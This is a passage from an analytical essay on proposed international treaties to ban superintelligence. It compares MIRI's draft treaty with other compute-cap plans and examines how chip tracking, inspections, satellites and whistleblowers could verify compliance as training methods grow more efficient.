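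Any member with credible evidence may take Protective Actions on its own, against members and non-members alike. The member must use proportionate force, explain publicly what it is targeting, and stop once the threat is over. The Council reviews the action, and members promise not to retaliate against a member whose action meets the rules. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty has made no such promise, so the clause would do little to protect a member that attacked it. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 airstrikes on its nuclear sites as precedents, but acknowledge that these show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures would work here.

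A country may leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it must first disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack it. The authors admit that it is hard to hold a determined state to such terms, since North Korea left the NPT and went on developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install kill switches in each other's clusters.

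### Stages on the way in and conditions for the way out

Scher and colleagues describe six stages to show how governments might reach the full agreement and what might follow it. They offer the stages as an illustration rather than a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. In the second, the two governments exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them, and in the fourth the limits take effect. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth the world builds it safely.

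Starting small lets governments act before they are ready for a ban, and many arms control agreements developed this way. But AI can keep advancing during the first three stages. The paper itself warns that delay lets chips spread. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, inspectors must also monitor how people run AI, which is more intrusive than monitoring how they train it. The scenario has no dates, so governments could follow it and still reach the fourth stage too late.

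Bringing existing chips under control would take time as well. Governments would begin with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and reach those above 1,000 by the tenth day. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but under the timeline in an appendix, the smallest clusters would take until the second year.

Formally, the agreement has no end date, but the authors hope that governments will eventually be able to lift the restrictions. Their suggested conditions include:

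- a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend;
- a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

These conditions presuppose the conditional claim, because nobody could meet them if the strict impossibility claim were true. Even if the conditional claim is true, it is unclear how researchers could compile a convincing record while the treaty stops them from building more capable systems to study.

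### Three other designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ceiling on training compute and left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, has since published *A Narrow Path*, a broader plan. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, since revised) proposes the same ceiling but relies more on chips and courts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. The thresholds below come mainly from a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

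| | MIRI's draft | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Monitoring or licensing of training from | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| Monitoring or licensing of clusters from | 16 H100s | About 100 H100s (10^17 FLOP per second) | About 1,000 H100s (10^18 FLOP per second) | No figure |
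| What prevents violations | Bans on training and research; chips in monitored sites | Licenses for developers and data centers; kill switches | Chips that need regular permission to run; legal liability | Limits built into chips; production and export controls |
| What detects them | Inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Inspectors, satellites, power monitoring | Usage reports from companies and chips | Chip registry, customer checks, inspections |
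| What punishes them | Sanctions, seizure of chips, military force | Regulators close projects and revoke licenses | Damages, court orders, criminal penalties for executives | Seizure of chips, fines |
| States outside | Most will join; the rest get no chips and may face force | International institutions will restrain them later | Export controls will push them to join | Export controls will keep chips from them |

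The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, while Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a prohibition. In either case, an expert panel would revise the figure as developers learned to reach the same performance with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to show what a pause would require, and say they do not assume the political will for one exists.

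*A Narrow Path* depends the most on new institutions. ControlAI's plan would require anyone training a model above 10^25 FLOP to obtain a license and submit plans for reducing its risks, including procedures for shutting it down. Operators of large data centers would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. It would also forbid, among other things, AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that can break out of their environment. The blogger starship006 (2024) objected that these conditions were fairly costly and that the measures needed to meet them would probably be unpopular. Aguirre supports the plan but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan does.

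*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes building enforcement into the chips, which would stop working without regular permission from a remote "governor". Aguirre believes current chips already have the features needed for a first version, but Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site because they expect that owners could get around today's security features. Aguirre would also hold developers liable, regardless of fault, for any harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Liability could deter a company, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign government running its own project.

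The designs also differ in whether they include ways to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list methods for finding hidden computing capacity, such as satellites, power monitoring and human informants. MIRI's draft includes most of these methods and *A Narrow Path* includes some, but the other two proposals include none. A registry of new chips would eventually cover most of the world's supply, but it would not reveal a data center that a government had filled before the registry existed.

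Aguirre's plan starts with one country, unlike MIRI's six-stage plan. In its *Appendixes*, the US government first asks companies not to exceed 10^27 FLOP, and tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not take similar steps. The US adopts rules on registration and chips within about a year, and an international agency follows. When Aguirre proposed this, nobody had yet trained a system with that much compute, so the first step would have placed little burden on companies and held back very little AI development.

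All this assumes that the United States and China each decide, for their own reasons, that they do not want superintelligence. Aguirre argues that a state close to winning the race would invite attack from its rivals, and that if several kept racing, AI itself would win. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This gives governments a reason to join only if they believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. MIRI's draft also provides for governments that do not believe this, which is one reason it includes military force.

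### A thousandfold difference in the ceiling

MIRI's draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP, while *Keep the Future Human* sets the cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27. By MIRI's figures for chip speed and price, a developer training for four months would need about 100 H100s to reach the lower cap, at a cost of roughly $3 million, and 100,000 H100s to reach the higher one, at about $3 billion. A well-funded startup could break the lower cap, but only a very large company or a state could break the higher one. Inspectors enforcing the higher cap would therefore have far fewer potential violators to monitor and much larger buildings to look for.

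The lower ceiling leaves more room for error. Nobody knows where the danger begins, but suppose that a system becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass MIRI's ceiling in less than three hours but would need almost four months to reach the dangerous level. Inspectors who noticed the violation early would have most of that time to stop it. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, they would have no time, because the first violation would already produce a dangerous system. A cluster ten times larger would reach the dangerous level in 12 days.

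The margin also shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of a thousand in a little over six years, and a developer could then do with 10^24 FLOP what now takes 10^27. This is one reason MIRI's ceiling is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

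The two ceilings measure slightly different things. If developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, Keep the Future Human counts the compute that went into both. It also limits the speed at which a system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre intends the 10^27 FLOP ceiling as a last barrier against superintelligence. He does not expect it to keep out every dangerous system, and relies on liability and regulation to discourage AI of roughly human ability.

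### Surveillance and concentrated power

Opponents of a ban can object that it would give governments tools they could use for repression. MIRI's draft gives governments a register of large chip clusters, information about what researchers are working on, and the power to forbid publication. It also lets two governments, one of them a one-party state, veto any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in any member country. Even in the United States, the legal basis for restricting privately produced research is uncertain. In 1979, the government tried to stop The Progressive from publishing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

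Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because, if a company built a superintelligence that did what the company wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. They would limit the new powers through narrow mandates, transparency and multilateral controls. They also note that close inspection has a precedent, since every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two resident federal inspectors.

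This comparison works for people who are unsure whether anyone could control a superintelligence. It is harder to use for someone who accepts the uncontrollability argument, because no small group could rule the world with a machine it didn't control. That person would have to argue instead that a risk of tyranny is better than probable extinction. Both arguments assume that the treaty works, but if it failed, people could live under the new surveillance and still face superintelligence.

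Keep the Future Human proposes lighter monitoring in response to the same worry. Aguirre would impose requirements on only a handful of large companies and collect figures on computing use without looking at data or models. He concedes that this would resemble nationalizing a country's computing power, but thinks it safer than a merger between governments and AI companies. The higher ceiling helps because a regulator monitoring clusters of 1,000 chips has far fewer places to watch than one monitoring clusters of 17.

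### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a ban would give up some useful AI and the American lead in the field, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialized ones, and that chip factories could stay open. But this would mainly preserve benefits people already have. If much more capable general systems would have produced new medicines, for example, a ban lasting decades could lead to many deaths that those medicines would have prevented.

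The paper replies that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high to accept. It argues that governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong reply if the chance is 10%, but an opponent who thinks it is one in ten thousand has little reason to accept it. The paper grants that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it plans for a longer one because nobody knows how long it would take to solve alignment.

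### What could still go wrong

Scher and colleagues call the numbers in the draft their best guesses. They find it hard to predict whether enforcement would succeed even if the political will existed. A member government might run a secret project, or a state might never join.

They also chose a milder treaty than they could have. It allows AI chips to remain, so a state that broke the rules might build superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would also lose the AI they use today. They are optimistic that strong verification, with the will to enforce it, would be enough to stop such a state in time.

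The paper also says that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They would then be like a laboratory that fears less careful rivals, and building first would make sense only if their greater care could change the result.

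## Could a ban be verified by tracking AI chips?

Leaders who fear a secret project need to know how likely inspectors are to find one. No treaty is "100% verifiable", according to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant cheating in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which also had to catch smaller violations that might need a political response, though Woolf found the two standards quite similar in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has a comparable aim. Its inspectors are supposed to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, according to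 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

These standards tolerate small violations because small violations do little harm. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, gives the example of China, which then had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons. Secretly making material for another 30 would not entirely upend the strategic balance. Ford thinks a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would be much harder to verify, because in a world without any, even one would be significant.

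A ban on superintelligence resembles nuclear abolition, but inspectors would have to meet a stricter standard. A state that discovers a rival's secret warhead can still respond, for instance by building its own. If the uncontrollability argument is right, nobody could offset a finished superintelligence, and building a second one would only add to the danger. Inspectors would therefore have to find the project early enough for someone to stop it before it succeeded. Their one advantage is that nobody already has a superintelligence to hide. As long as building one takes months of work on many chips, inspectors have that long to detect it.

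Woolf adds that verification should also deter cheating, which it can do even if detection isn't certain. A government that accepts the argument that superintelligence is uncontrollable has nothing to gain by cheating. A government or company that rejects the argument and expects to control what it builds is harder to deter. If it expects to gain nine times as much from success as it would lose by getting caught, only a chance of detection above 90% will deter it.

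Opponents of a treaty can always ask for more certainty than anyone can provide. According to the preface to Krass's book on verification, written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable. For a ban on superintelligence, the demand for near-certainty has a better basis, because it follows from the argument for the ban itself.

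### Why inspectors would follow the chips

Inspectors have no test that identifies a superintelligent program, so they would have to monitor what goes into making one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, compares the possible inputs. Electricity is hard to monitor for this purpose because it has so many other uses, and algorithms and data are hard to monitor because they take up so little space. AI chips are easier to account for because frontier developers need thousands of them and few companies can make them.

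Koopmanschap and Barten describe a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The finished chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. At about $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million, and they would draw about 10 megawatts (MW) around the clock.

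Lisa Thiergart and Aaron Scher, who was lead author on MIRI's draft treaty, had already argued for this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

Verifying a ban would take more than locating the chips, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a forbidden one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares them to uranium centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how they are configured and how long they run.

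Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips to permitted uses, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by task and found that the proposals focused mainly on the first.

Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations on declared chips but only half of those at hidden sites, a well-informed violator would use a hidden site and have an even chance of escaping detection.

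### Keeping monitored chips to permitted uses

Shavit's 2023 proposal is an early technical design for this task, and later work builds on it. It has four steps.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip records a fingerprint of the part of the AI model that is in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
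3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and ask for the transcript that matches each fingerprint.
4. They check, partly by rerunning pieces of the work, that the transcript really would have produced that model, and that the run kept to the rules.

The inspectors need to catch only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose the run uses a fraction q of all chips. If inspectors check s chips at random, the chance that they miss every one is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, they need

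s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Shavit's full formula also accounts for chips that have not recorded anything by the time an inspector looks. He works through a case with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Completing a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month would take about 1,300 of them. Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

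By this formula, raising confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of checks. Catching runs as small as MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would add more work, because inspectors would have to check about ten times as many chips, which would take about 2,300 people.

Detection within 30 days of the end of a training run would also be too late for a superintelligence. Shavit proposes looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling chips continuously, which again multiplies the number of checks. MIRI's low ceiling gives the same early warning but requires the same increase in inspectors.

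Shavit acknowledged gaps in the design. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Some chips would also have to remain exempt until someone found a straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modeling.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the field two years later, drawing on published research and interviews with 18 experts. Their first group of methods relies on the chips themselves. One existing feature makes a chip run only approved system software. Another, called Confidential Computing, would let an inspector run an agreed test on a company's model and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tested a version of this with Anthropic. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken comparable protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered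 in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

A second group of methods uses separate devices that inspectors could add to existing chips. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would compare these readings with the work the owner declared and rerun parts of that work on computers they trusted. The most thorough taps would require companies to redesign the hardware around their chips, and the most precise measurements might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of sensors. Nobody has fully solved the problem of inferring from the outside what a chip is computing.

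The resulting errors could hide a significant amount of computing. If measurements at a company with a million H100s were off by 1%, the company could use 10,000 chips for undeclared work. At the chip speed MIRI uses, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, although they would need over three years to reach 10^27. Baker and colleagues think this kind of monitoring suits situations in which a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

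The third group relies on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and espionage. Governments could start using these methods soonest because they need little new technology. Developing a frontier model has also involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Still, a violator could rely on a small, carefully vetted team, and would need fewer people as AI took over more of the engineering.

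Baker and colleagues outline plausible answers to every difficulty they found with these main methods. But they think violators could probably get around both the chip-based methods and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. In early 2025, hardly anyone was working on most of the problems they list. By comparison, more than 50 years of nuclear arms control have produced over a dozen agreements with verification requirements, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

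A ban may not have to wait for this research. Koopmanschap and Barten fall back on the rule in MIRI's draft that operators must switch off hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. In the worst case, the operator shuts down the whole facility. A shutdown would take away computing that people want, and a government that relied on it heavily might stop supporting the treaty. Better verification methods would mainly let more permitted work continue.

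AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is similarly optimistic about on-site inspection. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for a declared data center with inspectors inside, but an undeclared data center would be much harder to monitor.

### Tracking new chips

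To keep new chips from reaching such places, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on much the same tracking and sales controls as MIRI's draft, and consider them technically sufficient at present. If tracking failed, governments could stop production, because so few plants make the chips. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex.

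Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips throughout their working lives, using inspections and perhaps cameras and hard-to-fake identification marks. This is technically easier than working out what a chip is computing, although chips already in use would be a challenge.

Smugglers get advanced chips into China despite US export controls, but those controls are a poor test of a treaty because China's government opposes them. China has built several large computing clusters with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. On November 29, 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett was still discussing what Washington would do if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, as reported in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances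 domestic alternatives*. So even a government with a strong interest in tracking these chips could not yet say where some of them were. Under a treaty, China would help track chips, which would make smuggling them into the country harder, but chips that arrived before the treaty would still be there.

A chip can also stay where its owner registered it while somebody in another country uses it. Chinese developers have trained models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now covers some of this remote access, and certain operators need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue. A registry would therefore need to record customers as well as chips.

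China's own chip industry makes the supply chain less narrow. Huawei has linked hundreds of thousands of its chips into clusters, and DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei hardware, according to people cited by the Hindustan Times. Monitoring TSMC would miss chips that Huawei can get from Chinese factories, so the scheme works only if China opens those factories to monitoring too. A Chinese telecom expert told the Global Times that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which leaves one bottleneck outside the country.

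### Finding chips that nobody has declared

If governments can track all new chips, inspectors only have to search for chips that someone withheld when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at this task.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of how many chips could be missing on data from Epoch AI, a research group that used public information to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

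A government with a list of buyers would still have a lot of searching to do to find the chips. In a separate project, Epoch located only about 15% of them, or roughly three million. It was looking for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies would presumably find many more.

Satellites are the main way to search without another government's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents might need only 2,000 square meters, but it needs powerful cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. With a tenth as many chips, the site's cooling equipment would look like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with a hundredth as many would fit inside a 12-meter container.

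Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody tries to hide them. The times in the table below assume the chips run at the speed MIRI uses in its calculations.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Can outsiders find it if nobody conceals it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |
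| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | A little over a day | More than 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | With difficulty | 12 days | 33 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very unlikely from its appearance | 4 months | 330 years |

The 10 MW figure depends on a single study, a limitation Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge in their paper. In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every facility in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish where detection stops working. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that no public study shows.

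Even with a high detection rate, the program could also mistake many ordinary buildings for data centers. If it did so for one in every thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads, which inspectors would have to follow up while a real project continued.

Electricity records could narrow the search if the local utility cooperated, and a building that looks normal in satellite images might still stand out by its power use. But a steady 10 MW load is not enough to identify an AI facility. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide are above that size, and factories, universities and cryptocurrency mines can have similar loads.

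Concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They call this range very uncertain and their work on concealment incomplete. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what legal and commercial obstacles inspectors would face.

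Human sources might fill part of the gap. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A larger hidden site can also require more builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including some aimed at covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, which can help inspectors decide what to try first but doesn't estimate how often each method would detect a violation.

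### Who would get caught?

A company acting without its government's help would have little chance of hiding a large project, because it would have to keep its employees quiet and its government could search its premises and demand its records. A state that misused declared chips would also run a high risk of being caught. It could obstruct the inspectors, but Shavit, like Baker and colleagues, would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. A state that began acquiring chips only after the treaty took effect would have to divert them from a supply chain monitored by inspectors or secretly build a chip factory.

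The system might miss a state that had set chips aside before signing. Its security services could vet a small staff and watch them closely, and it would not have to buy anything that inspectors were tracking. China and the United States are the most obvious candidates because they have so many chips, but a smaller state with 10,000 would also be hard to rule out.

The larger such a project is, the less time others would have to discover it. Suppose that informants and spies have a 30% chance of exposing it each year. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The people involved would have to keep quiet throughout, and the chance of exposure before the site finished would be about 70%. A site with 100,000 would need only four months, which would lower that chance to about 11%, although the larger site would be easier to see.

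A verifier could therefore be fairly confident that nobody was training a system far above 10^27 FLOP, but could not rule out that someone had passed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. A hidden site too small for satellites to find reliably could pass that ceiling in under two weeks. Whether this matters depends on how much computing power superintelligence requires, which nobody knows and better methods could reduce. If it takes 100,000 chips running for several years, inspectors might well meet the standard that the uncontrollability argument sets. If 10,000 chips running for a few months are enough, a state could finish before anyone found the site.

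## How long would control of computing power keep working?

A violator needs less computing power as researchers find better methods. One such method, "mixture of experts", divides a model into parts and runs only a few of them on each piece of text, so training takes fewer operations. Developers can also choose better training data or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can get before each part of a control system stops working. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones have no obvious minimum size, because inspectors deal with each chip individually, although the cost rises as more people become able to cheat. The search for undeclared chips stops working below around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Governments can lower a treaty's ceiling as methods improve, but that doesn't make smaller sites easier to find. Control of computing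 power therefore lasts until somebody can build a dangerous system at a site that inspectors would probably miss.

### How fast do methods improve?

In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several co-authors estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, or fallen close to threefold each year. They used data on language models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's draft treaty cites a similar trend. But the data end before developers began training models to reason at length, and predicting text is a narrow measure of what a model can do.

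Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of coding, mathematics and other skills instead. Such tests go out of date quickly, since old models score close to zero on new tests and new models get nearly full marks on old ones. To compare models that never took the same test, they fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, to the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

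C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of test b. The slope α_b measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because every model is on the same scale, researchers can compare how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same capability. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

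A single measure of overall capability doesn't show how a model's abilities vary across skills. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted. A violator who wanted only certain skills might therefore need less compute than the general trend suggests.

Small projects may also gain less from new methods than large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements behave this way, the rate of improvement measured on the largest models overstates how quickly a small hidden site catches up.

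On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The disclosure gives a level of compute and not a rate, so it can't settle whether three or six is the better estimate. But it does affect the choice of ceiling, since *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set theirs at 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times what any of those models took.

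Anthropic has already lowered the amount of training compute at which it thinks regulation should start. When it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, it used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a state has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, for a total of 4 × 10^18. (MIRI assumes chips about two and a half times as fast, which would bring the dates below forward by six to ten months.) The hidden chips can do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and 10^26, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, in about 290 days.

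Now suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. That is 29 times what the site can do in 100 days. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the capability comes within the site's reach after

t = log(10^27 / (3.5 × 10^25)) / log r years.

This gives about three years if r is 3, and a little under two if r is 6.

Nobody knows whether 10^27 FLOP is the right figure, but each extra factor of ten adds only 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1.3 years at the faster one. Even if the capability takes 10^30 FLOP today, the site reaches it in about nine years at the slower rate or about six at the faster. If methods keep improving at these rates, control of computing power will work for years but probably not for decades.

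The example leaves out several things that would slow the violator down. A successful training run comes after many experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The state would also need good training data and people who know how to run a large project.

A hidden project would also need the new methods, and under a treaty it might have nobody to copy them from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the Americans' models and proven techniques. A hidden project would be worse off than that, because no legal developer would be pushing ahead of it.

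Other factors left out of this calculation would help the violator. It could train for a year instead of 100 days, and it could start from an existing model. Training after the initial stage can add a lot of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the initial stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index, according to figures that Radar Digital took from Kaplan's article. The hidden site would pass MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models in about seven hours.

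Kaplan's disclosure worried people who had been counting on chip controls. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to Plan A, a proposal for an international pause. Under Plan A, developers could safely publish new algorithms because monitors would watch every cluster able to exploit them. backslashN suggested that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they weren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5 × 10^27. Nesov is right, but on the figures above, a higher compute requirement would delay the problem by a few years at most, unless something slows the research itself.

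### Could a treaty slow the research?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make research into new AI algorithms illegal. The If Anyone Builds It page *Why a research ban?* gives the example of a 2017 paper, whose algorithm made it practical to train language models on specialized commercial chips and set off the models' rapid development. Nobody knows whether it will take one more breakthrough or five to build AIs that can build smarter AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might share results through underground networks. But they expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

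Limits on chips would not be enough by themselves. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett, Scher's colleague at MIRI, of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of these innovations using fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in less than four days, and MIRI's draft lets anyone own 16 without declaring them.

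Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large training runs, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which ones will help at the frontier. This is a serious obstacle for a rogue academic but less of one for a state with 10,000 hidden chips, which could run 1,250 eight-chip experiments at once and then test the best results on the whole cluster.

Scher's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups, which target covert projects, declared organizations, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

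Within declared organizations, AI software could screen code and experiment logs and pass only suspicious items to human inspectors. Someone would have to make sure that the screening happened and that nobody could trick the AI. Companies might also have to register their research plans in advance, so that violators could not easily claim they had done forbidden work by accident.

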